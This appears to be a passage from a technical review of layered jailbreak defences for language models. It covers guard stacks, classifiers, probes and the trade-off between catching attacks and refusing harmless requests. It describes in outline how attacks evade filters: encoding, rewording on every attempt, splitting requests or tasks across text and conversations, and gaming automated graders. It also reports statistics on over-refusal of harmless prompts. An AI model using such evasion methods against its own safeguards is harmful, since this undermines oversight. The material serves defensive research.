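Zhang and colleagues say that combining an encoding with repeated attempts is far more effective than the separate effects of the two added together. Against SAGE on one small model, a single attempt with the encoding succeeded 4.69 per cent of the time, and 100 attempts with random character changes succeeded on 3 per cent of requests. One hundred attempts with the encoding succeeded on 67 per cent of requests, about nine times the sum of the other two figures.

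That sum is a poor baseline because it includes only one attempt with the encoding. If every attempt had an independent 4.69 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts would succeed about 99 per cent of the time, well above the observed 67 per cent. The same calculation gives about 83 and 20 per cent for the other two small models, whose observed rates were 22 and 15 per cent. Observed rates would fall short in this way if some requests were much harder than others. So the "sum of the parts" comparison doesn't show that the encoding and repetition reinforce each other.

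The paper's factorial experiment is a better test. It varied the encoding and the wording separately on one small model, with 100 attempts per request throughout. The numbers are requests lost out of 100.

| Prompts sent | No defence | SAGE | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, identical each time | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Plain request, reworded each time | 69 | Not tested | 52 |
| Encoded request, identical each time | 95 | 67 | 13 |
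| Encoded request, reworded each time | 99 | 74 | 57 |

Repeated attempts succeeded on 67 per cent of requests when they were encoded but only 7 per cent when they were plain, so repetition alone does not explain the higher rate. The encoding accounts for the 60-point difference (95 per cent interval 49 to 70). This is partly because the model was more likely to answer encoded requests even without a defence. But SAGE was also less effective against them, cutting the number that succeeded by only 29 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for plain requests.

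Llama Guard was instead weak against rewording. Using a new wording of the encoded request on each attempt raised its failures from 13 to 57. Adding the encoding to requests that were already reworded each time raised them only from 52 to 57, which could be chance. The guard always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, so repeating a blocked prompt doesn't work, but each new wording may get through.

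The size of the encoding effect is less certain than the contrast between the two defences. After Zhang and colleagues corrected an error in how they had written the encoding, two new runs gave 61 and 59 lost requests instead of 67. The judge model rated only 24 of the original 67 as producing specific, usable harmful information. The factorial experiment also covers only one small model.

Zhang and colleagues suggest combining the two defences, which have different weaknesses. Llama Guard stopped most of the identical encoded prompts that got past SAGE. SAGE did better against random character changes, missing 3 requests while Llama Guard missed 16. But encoded requests with new wording each time got past each defence alone more than half the time. The researchers have not tested whether the combination would stop those requests, or how many harmless requests it would refuse.

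## Experiments that stack several defences, and what the layers cost

Running two different defences together, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, is standard advice, but researchers have rarely measured the benefits and drawbacks. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested defences alone and together at three positions: input guards, defences that change the prompt, and output guards that read the prompt along with the answer. Their strongest recommended stack cut the success of five published attacks by 97 per cent on average. It also delayed answers by about two seconds and refused roughly 8 per cent of harmless prompts on borderline topics.

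### Choosing the attacks and the layers

Luo and Han started with 19 attacks and 15 defences, too many to test in every combination, so they narrowed the choice in four steps.

Luo and Han first sorted the attacks into five groups and allowed every attack in a group the same number of attempts per request, from 5 to 80. The number of attempts matters because even undisguised requests succeeded 58 per cent of the time within 5 attempts on Vicuna, and 98 per cent within 80. After trials on six models, they kept five attacks. Two use optimised strings, one restricts how the model may phrase its reply, and one hides the request in a longer structured text. The fifth has a language model reword the request and nest it in a scenario, so it already combines two transformations. They dropped role-play personas, which did worse than undisguised requests on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

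The second step measured how much the defences reduced the quality of answers to ordinary users. Three models answered a standard set of everyday instructions with and without each defence, and a judge model compared their answers with a reference model's. At each position, Luo and Han kept up to four single defences, up to four pairs and so on, choosing those that reduced quality the least. This eliminated SmoothLLM and OpenAI's moderation service before the researchers had measured how many attacks either would stop.

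In the third step, they ran the five attacks against the remaining defences on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. In the fourth, they combined the best defences from different positions. If an attack's success rate is *S* without a defence and *S*′ with it, the reduction is

(*S* − *S*′)/*S*,

so a fall from 90 to 9 per cent is a reduction of 90 per cent. The published figures average this reduction over the five attacks and two models.

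### Three recommended stacks

Luo and Han recommend a different stack for each of three priorities. When a stack has several guards at one position, any one of them can block the message.

| Priority | Layers, in order | Reduction in attack success, per cent | Change in answer quality, per cent | Size of added models, billion parameters | Change in response time, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
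| Security | Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard; safety reminder; Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and GuardReasoner | 97.4 | −9.2 | 43.1 | +2.16 |
| Answer quality | Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard; Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard | 94.6 | −7.8 | 35.1 | +0.48 |
| Low memory use | Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard | 86.7 | −9.6 | 7.1 | −0.02 |

They then repeated the test on two newer small models, using 200 harmful requests, most of which were not in the first set. They also sent 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Without the added defences, neither model refused any of these harmless prompts.

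| Model and stack | Reduction in attack success, per cent | Success of the best attack, per cent | Change in answer quality, per cent | Borderline harmless prompts refused, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, security | 100.0 | 0 | +1.4 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, answer quality | 92.3 | 1.0 | −1.9 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, low memory use | 90.4 | 21.5 | −6.3 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, security | 96.3 | 16.5 | −0.5 | 8.0 |
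| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, answer quality | 96.1 | 13.0 | −2.5 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, low memory use | 84.8 | 57.0 | −10.1 | 1.2 |

The average reduction can hide a serious weakness. On GPT-5.4-mini, the second and third stacks have similar averages, 92.3 and 90.4 per cent, but the best attack succeeded on 1 per cent of requests against the second stack and 21.5 per cent against the third. The average weights every attack equally, including one that succeeded on only 2 per cent of requests without a defence. The second stack cut that rate to 0.5 per cent, which counted as a reduction of just 75 per cent. An attacker will use whichever method works best, so the highest remaining success rate is a better guide to the risk.

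The attack that rewords and nests a request did best against the low-memory stack on all four models. Against that stack, it succeeded on 43 per cent of requests on Vicuna and 57 per cent on GPT-3.5, compared with only 5 and 7 per cent against the security stack. This is fairly direct evidence that more layers can stop a combined attack that gets past a smaller stack. Luo and Han did not test rewording and nesting separately, so their results don't show whether combining them made the attack harder to stop.

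### Changing the prompt

Defences that only changed the prompt were much weaker than guards. On Vicuna and GPT-3.5, they cut attack success by 2.1 to 30.5 per cent. Most of these defences add text to the prompt, such as the safety reminder or ten examples of refusals, instead of rewording it.

The best result came from adding the examples first and then the reminder. Reversing the order lowered the reduction from 30.5 to 21.9 per cent. Order changes the prompt the model receives, because the second defence works on text that the first has already changed. But about two-thirds of the difference comes from one string attack on GPT-3.5, which succeeded on 22 per cent of requests in the better order and 78 per cent in the other. Order clearly mattered in that case, but the average is weak evidence of how much it would matter elsewhere.

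The better order also reduced answer quality more, by 13.9 per cent compared with 9.7. Prompt Guard 2, a classifier with 86 million parameters, cut attack success by 54 per cent and answer quality by 0.8 per cent. A developer who can add only one layer would usually do better with a small guard than with either pair of prompt changes.

A prompt change can also affect the layers after it. The reminder alone cut attack success by 18.1 per cent, and a pair of output guards cut it by 83.7 per cent. If the two layers worked independently, together they would cut it by about 87 per cent, but the measured reduction was still 83.7 per cent.

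Adding the reminder to a larger stack had opposite effects on different attacks. The success rate of the attack that hides a request in a longer text fell from 19 to 5 per cent on Vicuna and from 15 to 6 per cent on GPT-3.5. But the success rate of the reworded and nested requests rose from 1 to 5 per cent on Vicuna and from 1 to 7 per cent on GPT-3.5. Some of that rise may be chance, since each test used only 100 requests. The reminder may also have made the models write more cautious answers that were still harmful but that the output guards were less likely to flag.

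### Two guards with a shared weakness

Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard cut attack success by 67.0 and 70.8 per cent when each was the only output guard, which left 33.0 and 29.2 per cent of the original successes. If their misses were independent, the two together would leave

0.330 × 0.292 = 0.096,

or 9.6 per cent, a reduction of about 90 per cent. The measured reduction was 83.7 per cent, so 16.3 per cent of the successes remained.

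This is only a rough check because the figures are averages over different attacks. Suppose both guards stop every prompt from one attack and none from another. Each has an average reduction of 50 per cent, and multiplying their miss rates predicts a reduction of 75 per cent for the pair. The actual reduction is still 50 per cent because the second attack gets past both guards.

Something similar happened in Luo and Han's tests. Against requests hidden in a longer text, Llama Guard cut success by only 3 per cent, and WildGuard cut it by 35 to 40 per cent. Multiplying the shares of attack success that remain after each guard, separately for each attack and model, and then averaging the results gives a reduction of 83.6 per cent, almost exactly the measured figure. Most of the gap therefore comes from a type of attack that both guards handle badly.

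The match is close partly because two errors offset each other, so it does not show that the guards' misses are independent within each type of attack. One error appears in a string attack on Vicuna, with 15 attempts at each of 100 requests. About 1,249 of the 1,500 attempts succeeded without a filter. Llama Guard let about 22 through and WildGuard about 93. If their misses were independent, one or two attempts would have got past both guards, but 11 did. These came from only four requests, perhaps ones where the guards and the judge disagreed about what was harmful.

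The other error appears when an attack allows many attempts. A request counts as a successful attack on a guard if any attempt gets past it. If the third attempt gets past Llama Guard and the fiftieth gets past WildGuard, the request counts as a success against each guard in separate tests, but it gets past the pair only if the same attempt gets past both. Multiplying the guards' separate attack success rates over many attempts can therefore make the pair look weaker than it is.

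Guards that work in different ways may share fewer misses. In Yang's tests on the actions of AI agents, two language models often missed the same dangerous action. A set of text-matching rules paired with one model missed 1.3 per cent of the dangerous actions, close to the 1.4 per cent expected if their errors were independent. Yang also found that improving a layer does not necessarily improve the stack. Adding rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but did not stop any action that had got past three models. None of the actions in the study were written to evade the rules, whereas a jailbreak can avoid known patterns of text.

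### Refusing more or judging better

A defence can stop more attacks simply by making a model refuse more often. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect safety shift and distinguishes it from harmfulness discrimination, in which the model gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

In one study, researchers asked a model whether it would comply with each request and measured the probability it assigned to refusing. For each defence, they calculated how much the average probability changed for harmful and harmless requests, and whether the two sets of probabilities moved further apart. Safety reminders and safety training generally made the model more likely to refuse both kinds of request. Defences that first had the model describe an image or identify the purpose of a request tended to widen the gap between the two.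 Random changes to the text or image had little effect.

Long and colleagues mainly used LLaVA-1.5, an open model that accepts images and text. They tested defences that act on the model or its input, not separate filters. The table shows how often the 13-billion-parameter version actually refused. The harmful words in MM-SafetyBench are mostly hidden in images, while MOSSBench contains harmless requests that look alarming.

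| Defence | MM-SafetyBench: harmful requests refused, per cent | MM-SafetyBench: harmless requests refused, per cent | MOSSBench: harmful requests refused, per cent | MOSSBench: harmless requests refused, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 30 | 4 |
| Safety reminder | 18 | 4 | 47 | 8 |
| Safety training | 13 | 2 | 49 | 12 |
| Reminder and safety training | 35 | 4 | 74 | 38 |
| Identify purpose | 11 | 4 | 26 | 3 |
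| Identify purpose, with reminder | 27 | 4 | 49 | 10 |

On MM-SafetyBench, adding safety training to the reminder raises refusals of harmful requests from 18 to 35 per cent, while refusals of harmless ones stay at 4 per cent. On MOSSBench, refusals of harmful requests rise from 47 to 74 per cent, but refusals of harmless ones also rise, from 8 to 38 per cent. A test set made only of obviously innocent requests would miss most of this rise in refusals of harmless requests.

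Long and colleagues recommend pairing a defence that increases refusals with one that improves discrimination. Their results only partly support this. On MM-SafetyBench, identifying the purpose of a request made the reminder more effective, but on MOSSBench the pair did about as well as the reminder alone. The researchers counted refusals by searching for standard phrases and did not check whether the other answers were useful.

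A text-only test on a Llama model produced the same two patterns in refusal probabilities, but those probabilities are an imperfect guide to behaviour. On the image model, the rank correlation between predicted and actual refusals across defences was 0.59, where 1 would mean that both put the defences in the same order. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) found that guards based on language models generally caught more attacks but also flagged more harmless prompts. A new layer improves discrimination only if it catches enough extra attacks to justify the extra refusals.

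### How wrongful refusals add up

When any layer can block a message, independent mistakes add up. If *n* layers each wrongly block a share *f* of harmless requests, the stack blocks

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

Five layers that each block 2 per cent would together block 9.6 per cent.

Interactions between layers can make the total refusal rate for harmless prompts higher than this formula predicts. Alotaibi and Ahmed built a seven-layer stack and calculated from tests of single layers that it would refuse 60 per cent of harmless prompts. The assembled stack refused 83 per cent. Some of its layers change the prompt or the model's answers, which may have made other layers more likely to refuse harmless requests.

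The same researchers had set four of the layers to block 1 per cent of a collection of ordinary instructions, but those settings blocked a different share of other harmless text. Luo and Han's low-memory stack has a similar discrepancy. It refused only 3 of the 250 borderline prompts but reduced answer quality on everyday instructions by 6 to 10 per cent. Its guards can only block an answer, not change it, so they probably refused a noticeable share of those instructions.

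False positives also accumulate when a filter makes many decisions for one person. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested defences for an AI agent that stores memories from earlier conversations. One defence checked ten stored memories before each answer and dropped 2.2 per cent of them, although no attacker had planted any. As a result, 14.9 per cent of questions lost at least one memory, compared with about 20 per cent if the drops had been independent. A reviewer judged only 2 of 50 sampled drops justified, but Bhowmik detected no loss of accuracy in the answers. A chatbot user would be more likely to notice a mistake, because wrongly blocking a message stops the conversation.

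The rarity of harmful requests makes the problem worse. If a share π of requests are harmful and a filter catches a share *r* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the proportion of flagged requests that are actually harmful is

π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that monitor language models, gives an example in which 8 per cent of all queries are malicious, but only 44 per cent of flagged queries are. A filter that catches 90 per cent of malicious queries and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others would produce this result. Harmful requests may make up much less than 8 per cent of queries on an ordinary service.

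Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages are harmful, and a filter catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It stops 90 harmful messages and refuses 999 harmless ones, or about 11 wrongful refusals for each harmful message stopped. A second filter with the same error rates but independent mistakes stops 9 of the remaining 10 harmful messages and refuses another 989 harmless ones, or about 110 wrongful refusals for each additional harmful message stopped. If the second filter shares many of the first one's misses and stops only 4 or 5 of the 10, that ratio rises to about 200 to 250.

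The developer could instead block a message only when both filters flag it. If the filters make mistakes independently, this rule would stop 81 of the 100 attacks and wrongly refuse about 10 messages instead of 1,988. The better arrangement depends on how much harm an attack could do, so a developer might let either filter block requests about biological weapons but require both to agree on less dangerous topics.

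### Quality, delay and computing

Luo and Han's quality score is useful for spotting large losses, but differences of a point or so mean little. A stack that included GuardReasoner, which can block answers but can't improve them, lost 9.2 per cent of its quality score, while the same stack without it lost 10.2 per cent. The guard can't have caused that improvement, so the difference probably comes from variation between runs or in the scoring. The 1.4 percentage points between the recommended security and quality stacks are therefore weak evidence that one gives better answers.

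An earlier version of Bhowmik's study reported that the memory check reduced accuracy by 4.4 points, but that test had used a different model from the undefended baseline. Switching models accounted for 2.9 of those points, and Bhowmik could not distinguish the remaining 1.5 from zero.

In Luo and Han's study, the delay came mainly from GuardReasoner, an output guard that reasons before giving its verdict. They used Wang and colleagues' measure of delay, the difference in average response time with and without the defences. Adding GuardReasoner to the other two output guards increased the delay from 0.13 to 1.85 seconds, which users would notice. Leaving it out of the security stack would have removed the delay altogether, and for the attacks tested, the reduction in attack success would have fallen only from 97.4 to 96.7 per cent.

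*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) also found that detailed reasoning made guards more robust but required much more computing. GPT-4o took nearly a second per message when used as a guard.

Some defences reduced the average response time. The reminder alone cut it by half a second, probably because the model wrote shorter answers. Refusals are also short, so an average can hide a longer wait for people who get a real answer. Long and colleagues timed 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests separately. With a reminder and safety training, response time fell from 3.5 to 1.9 seconds for harmful requests but rose from 3.6 to 4.3 seconds for harmless ones.

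The models added by the security stack have 43.1 billion parameters together, which take about 86 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each. Luo and Han measured the delay the stack caused when protecting a model with only 8 billion parameters, so the defences were more than five times as large as the model. The same guards would add a much smaller share to the cost of running a very large model, which makes stacking easier for a big commercial service than for someone who runs a small model.

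Layers that call a model also increase the number of tokens a service processes. In Bhowmik's tests, two such defences increased token use by 1.5 and 3.0 per cent separately and by 4.5 per cent together. These increases add up, unlike attack success and wrongful refusals, which depend on how the layers interact.

### Fixed attacks and separately chosen layers

Luo and Han picked the five attacks for their success against models without added defences, and acknowledge that this may leave out attacks that target a particular defence. They did not adapt the attacks to the stacks or test conversations that build up to a harmful request over several turns. The repeat used new models and requests but the same five attacks, so it does not show how the stacks would handle new attacks.

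The experiments also left out the most advanced commercial models, partly because the attacks almost never worked on them in early trials. The judge model matched human labels on 90 per cent of answers from defended models, so some of the few remaining successful attacks may be labelling mistakes. The harmless prompts were not disguised, so the false positive rates don't cover people who have honest reasons to send translations, encoded text or fiction.

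The selection procedure relies on the best layers at each position also working best together. Luo and Han note that two weaker layers might combine better than two strong ones, and that a change to the prompt can affect the output guard. Their results for the reminder suggest that such effects occur. The procedure could therefore have discarded a good combination early, and the three recommendations are only the best of the stacks they tested.

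Alotaibi and Ahmed's attackers did adapt to the defences. Against one automated attack, the guard model in their stack cut the success rate from 74 to 3 per cent. A layer that votes over altered copies of the prompt cut it to 65 per cent, and the other five layers had no clear effect when used alone. A different attack, which had a model rewrite its own prompts, succeeded against the guard 19 per cent of the time with one-thirtieth as many attempts, so the 3 per cent figure measured the guard's strength against only one attacker. In every comparison precise enough to tell, more attacks got through the full stack than estimates based on single layers had predicted.

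## Filters built for combined attacks: wider training and a wider view

Developers can plan for combined attacks from the start, instead of stacking separately chosen layers and finding out afterwards how they interact. One way is to train a defence on combined attacks. Another is to give the filter more to judge, such as the request together with the answer, the whole conversation, or the activity of many accounts.

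### Training on combinations

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes an early attempt to train on combinations of tricks that ordinary users had invented. The researchers took conversations that OpenAI's moderation service had flagged in two public collections of chat logs, and kept about 16,850 prompts that got harmful answers from a lightly protected model. They read about 200 of these prompts and named 35 tactics, then used GPT-4 to search the prompts for those tactics and new ones. GPT-4 found about 105,000 uses, which the researchers grouped into 5,700 distinct tactics. The average prompt contained about six, although GPT-4 counted small touches, such as an opening disclaimer, as separate tactics.

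The researchers made training data by having language models rewrite plain harmful requests using two to seven randomly chosen tactics. Filters discarded rewrites that had strayed from the subject or become harmless. The researchers disguised harmless requests in the same way. The resulting collection, WildJailbreak, has about 262,000 prompts, covering harmful and harmless requests in both plain and disguised form. Each prompt comes with a model answer, which is a refusal if the request is harmful and a helpful reply if it is harmless.

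The researchers then trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on ordinary instructions plus different parts of the collection. The table gives percentages, with one prompt per request.

| Safety examples used in training | Plain harmful requests answered | Disguised harmful requests answered | Disguised harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 0.8 |
| All four kinds | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
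| Harmful only, plain and disguised | 5.7 | 0.2 | 54.4 |
| Plain only, harmful and harmless | 1.9 | 57.5 | 1.2 |
| Disguised only, harmful and harmless | 20.8 | 2.5 | 2.8 |

Trained without harmless examples, the model learned to refuse the disguise itself and rejected more than half of the harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. It refused only 10.0 per cent of plain harmless requests that sounded alarming, compared with 8.8 per cent for the model trained on everything, so a test without disguises would have missed almost the whole problem. Adding disguised harmless requests to the training data removed the problem, but the model then let through slightly more attacks.

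The disguised test prompts came from the same procedure as the training data, so the 1.7 per cent figure covers only familiar kinds of attack. On a separate set of jailbreaks written by users, training on the full collection cut the attack success rate from 66 to 14 per cent.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, ran a harder test on a newer Llama model trained on WildJailbreak. For an attack that varies prompts written by users, the training cut the success rate from 86 to 6 per cent. For PAIR, which adapts its prompts to the model's replies, the rate fell only from 74 to 67 per cent. The result for an attack that rewords a request and nests it in a scenario depended on the judge model. The rate fell by less than 2 percentage points, from about 34 to 32 per cent, under one judge, and from 24 to 12 per cent under another. Cao and colleagues were comparing WildJailbreak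 with their own method, so they had a reason to want it to do badly. But their results match Nasr and colleagues' finding that defences that stop known attacks often fail against attackers who adapt.

Random mixing also covers very little of what is possible. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* reports more than 8 trillion ways to combine one request from the collection with two tactics. It describes a follow-up system that chooses the next combination based on what has already worked on the target. This can find a particular model's weaknesses faster than random sampling.

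A small sample of the combinations may be enough if new jailbreaks mostly reuse old ideas, as the 2025 paper *Adversarial Déjà Vu* proposes. It extracts the skills used in 32 papers on attacks, condenses them into a smaller dictionary of basic skills, and tests whether a few entries can account for attacks that were left out. It reports that the dictionary explained unseen attacks better as it covered more skills. Models trained on varied mixtures of skills, instead of complete attacks, reportedly resisted unseen attacks better with few extra refusals. The training result matters more to a defender, because a new attack may be easy to describe in terms of old skills and still get past a model trained on them, as combinations of familiar parts sometimes do.

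Cao and colleagues also found that adding three more kinds of attack to their training data improved resistance to two attacks that were not in it. One of the two resembles PAIR, which was in the training data, so this is only a modest test of resistance to new attacks.

Their own method trains the model to summarise the answer it would give, check the summary against a written safety policy, and then either answer or refuse. The user sees only the last part. The method is meant to work because a disguise can hide the purpose of a request, but the harm tends to become obvious once the model starts to answer. The PAIR attack succeeded on 30 per cent of requests against the first version of the trained model, and on 3 per cent against a second version trained further by reinforcement learning. On three tests of harmless requests, the first version refused an average of 5 per cent and the second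 3 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for the original model. The first version took between 14 and 33 per cent longer to answer mathematics problems. A variant that skipped the check for ordinary questions removed most of this delay.

### Written rules and synthetic examples

Anthropic trained separate filters on combined attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) began with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted and restricted kinds of content. The chemistry rules, for example, permit explanations of school chemistry and restrict help with obtaining controlled chemicals. To cover a new danger, the developer edits the list and generates new training data.

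A model without refusal training first writes requests and answers for every category on the list. Other programs vary these by translating or paraphrasing them, applying known jailbreaks, and combining several such changes. Another model invents new attacks, including long and multi-turn ones. The researchers add a large pool of harmless text collected from contractors rather than from users' conversations. They found that training on a wider range of transformations generally made the classifiers better at detecting attacks.

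They used this material to train two filters, an input classifier and an output classifier. The input classifier also learns to block attempts to agree on a code that would make the answer unreadable on its own. The output classifier, which doesn't receive the request, updates its estimate after every token and stops the answer when the estimate passes a threshold, so users can start reading before the check is complete.

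Anthropic tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it, and about 183 took an active part. They worked an estimated 4,720 hours (90 per cent interval 3,242 to 7,417). The company offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that obtained answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and paid out $95,000 in total. The testers knew how the system was built and learned which of their answers had passed, information an ordinary attacker would not have.

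None of the 113 reports obtained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nine reports did so for more than six questions. When the researchers required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report succeeded on more than five. They judged that many of the best reports had exploited the automatic grader, for instance with very long answers that touched on many of the expected points but weren't much use.

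However, the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary Claude traffic. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a more practical version with smaller classifiers, more permitted categories and new thresholds. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

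To test this version, the researchers generated attacks by combining known techniques and text transformations. They set aside 5,681 attempts that used techniques missing from the training data. The protected model refused more than 95 per cent of them, compared with 14 per cent without classifiers. This is good evidence that training on combinations carries over to new ones. But these were fixed attacks, and nobody spent thousands of hours trying to break this version. The long human test and the low refusal rate come from different systems, so they do not show that one filter achieved both.

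### Judging the request and the answer together

Anthropic's later tests exposed a weakness in using one classifier to check the message and another to check the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that scattered a request through harmless text and others that made the answer hard to understand without the request. The message and the answer looked harmful only when read together.

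Such disguises also make the protected model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2 per cent normally, but 49 and 32.3 per cent under two attacks of this general type. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore get worse answers. However, some attacks seem to degrade answers much less than others, so a defender cannot rely on this effect.

To close the gap, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier. It first judges the message, then judges the answer in small batches as the model writes it. It reads each batch alongside the message, including any instructions for disguising the answer. If the request was split into pieces, the model often has to reassemble it before answering, and the classifier can then recognise it. McKenzie and colleagues had worried that text written to fool an input guard might also fool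 an exchange classifier. Anthropic's tests do not rule this out, but they suggest that the extra context helps more than it hurts.

The table compares four systems that Anthropic built in turn. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Compute use is relative to the first system's.

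| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost | Live traffic refused, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073 |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Internal probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050 |

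Cunningham and colleagues say that the exchange classifier had less than half as many vulnerabilities per query as the separate classifiers, but the counts are too small to establish that. If the two systems were equally strong, and each query had the same small chance of exposing a weakness, the exchange classifier would account for two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. Even the final system's single vulnerability would have a probability of about 15 per cent, which is only mildly surprising.

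Pooling the three newer systems gives a stronger comparison, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries against 13 in 695,000. A difference that large in their favour would arise by chance a little under 5 per cent of the time. The calculation does not account for changes in the protected model or, for the last two systems, in the questions and rewards. Judging the exchange as a whole probably helps, but how much is uncertain.

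Jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions became harder to find. Testers found four against the separate classifiers, after an average of 27 hours' work by their own account, and one against the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the prototype, which also used separate classifiers. Strictness probably explains part of that success, because the prototype refused 44 per cent of traffic, whereas Anthropic set the later system to refuse about 0.1 per cent of a public set of conversations.

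Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but experts outside it did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Participants found none for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours, though the experience with its predecessor shows that results can depend heavily on who is attacking.

### A cheap check for every message

An exchange classifier based on a fairly large model takes a lot of computing to run on everything. Anthropic reduced the computing needed by screening in stages. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to refuse. A false alarm from the small classifier uses some extra computing but doesn't bother the user, so the developer can make it very sensitive. In the third system in the table, the small classifier passed on about 10 per cent of traffic.

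The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one. Suppose it uses 1 unit per exchange and the large one uses 3. Checking 100 exchanges with the large classifier alone takes 300 units. Checking all of them with the small one and ten with the large one takes 100 + 30 = 130. Cunningham and colleagues report a larger saving, a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier. Most of that saving came from a newer model and more efficient software, which had already cut compute to a third without staging.

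The final system further reduces the computation needed for the first stage by using a linear probe, a simple classifier that calculates a weighted sum of the protected model's internal signals. The model already produces these signals as it writes, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

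Training a probe to classify an unfinished answer is difficult because the labels apply to the complete exchange. Two answers can open with the same harmless sentence and only one of them later turn harmful. Standard training would push the probe towards a harm score of 50 per cent throughout the shared sentence. The researchers instead gave most weight to the places where the probe's harm score was highest, and averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a single alarming word would not trigger it. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges, the attack success rate against the best probe was roughly 1.4 per cent, almost as low as against the separate classifier.

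When the probe is suspicious, the larger classifier judges the exchange too, and the system combines their scores:

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier).

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the combined score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, which is below a threshold of zero, so the exchange goes through. In Luo and Han's stacks, any guard could block a message, but with averaging, a strongly negative score from one classifier can outweigh a positive score from the other. Averaging works best when the two make different mistakes, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with the separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other.

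A weakness of staged screening is that the larger classifier never checks an attack that keeps the probe's score low, so the system can be no more sensitive than its first stage.

In December 2025 the company tried the system on real traffic without acting on its verdicts. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of exchanges for a second check, and the system would have refused 0.05 per cent, or 5 in 10,000. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with the 0.38 per cent in the 2025 study, but the fairer comparison is in the table, where the rate fell from 0.073 to 0.050 per cent and the final system refused slightly more than the two before it.

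These figures are shares of all traffic, not false positive rates, because some of the refused messages may have been real attacks. They also apply to a filter for a few weapons-related subjects, which most people never mention, so the refusals mainly affect those who do. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable rise in wrongful refusals on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. An equally accurate filter for a broader subject, such as computer security, would interrupt many more people.

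Outsiders submitted the attacks, but Anthropic designed the systems, set the questions and graded the answers. The published failures make the results more credible, and other organisations have since tested models protected by such filters. Both studies also describe faults in the software around the classifiers. In the first, a bug let up to 128 more tokens of an answer reach the user after the output classifier had flagged it, and one tester's apparent universal jailbreak turned out to depend on this. Such a bug can defeat a good classifier, so developers have to test the complete service.

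### Tasks spread over several conversations

An exchange classifier can still only detect harm that appears in the exchange. A person can divide a harmful task into questions that each look harmless, ask them separately and combine the answers elsewhere.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, argue that a filter should limit how much forbidden knowledge someone gains in total, and not only block forbidden answers. They measure the gain by how far the model's answers raise a person's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question:

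leakage = *p*(after) × log(*p*(after) / *p*(before)).

Going from 10 to 90 per cent confidence counts as 0.9 × log 9, or about 1.98 with natural logarithms. Going from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent is also a ninefold rise, but it counts as only 0.02, because the person still doesn't know the answer.

Glukhov and colleagues prove that if a filter without memory keeps the expected leakage of any conversation below ε, *k* separate conversations can leak at most *k*ε, plus a term for any dependence between the answers. To keep the total leakage from 100 conversations within what it would accept from one, a developer has to reduce the limit for each to a hundredth. Honest users face the same limit, and a second theorem shows that this restricts how useful the model can be to anyone whose question overlaps with the forbidden knowledge.

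Developers can't use the theorems to set the limit for a real service, because they don't know what each attacker already believes. But the theorems do show why a filter with memory is appealing. It can be lenient with most people and become strict only when someone's questions together suggest misuse. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) calls such filters "stateful defenses". They record each account's past questions and answers and block the account if evidence of misuse accumulates.

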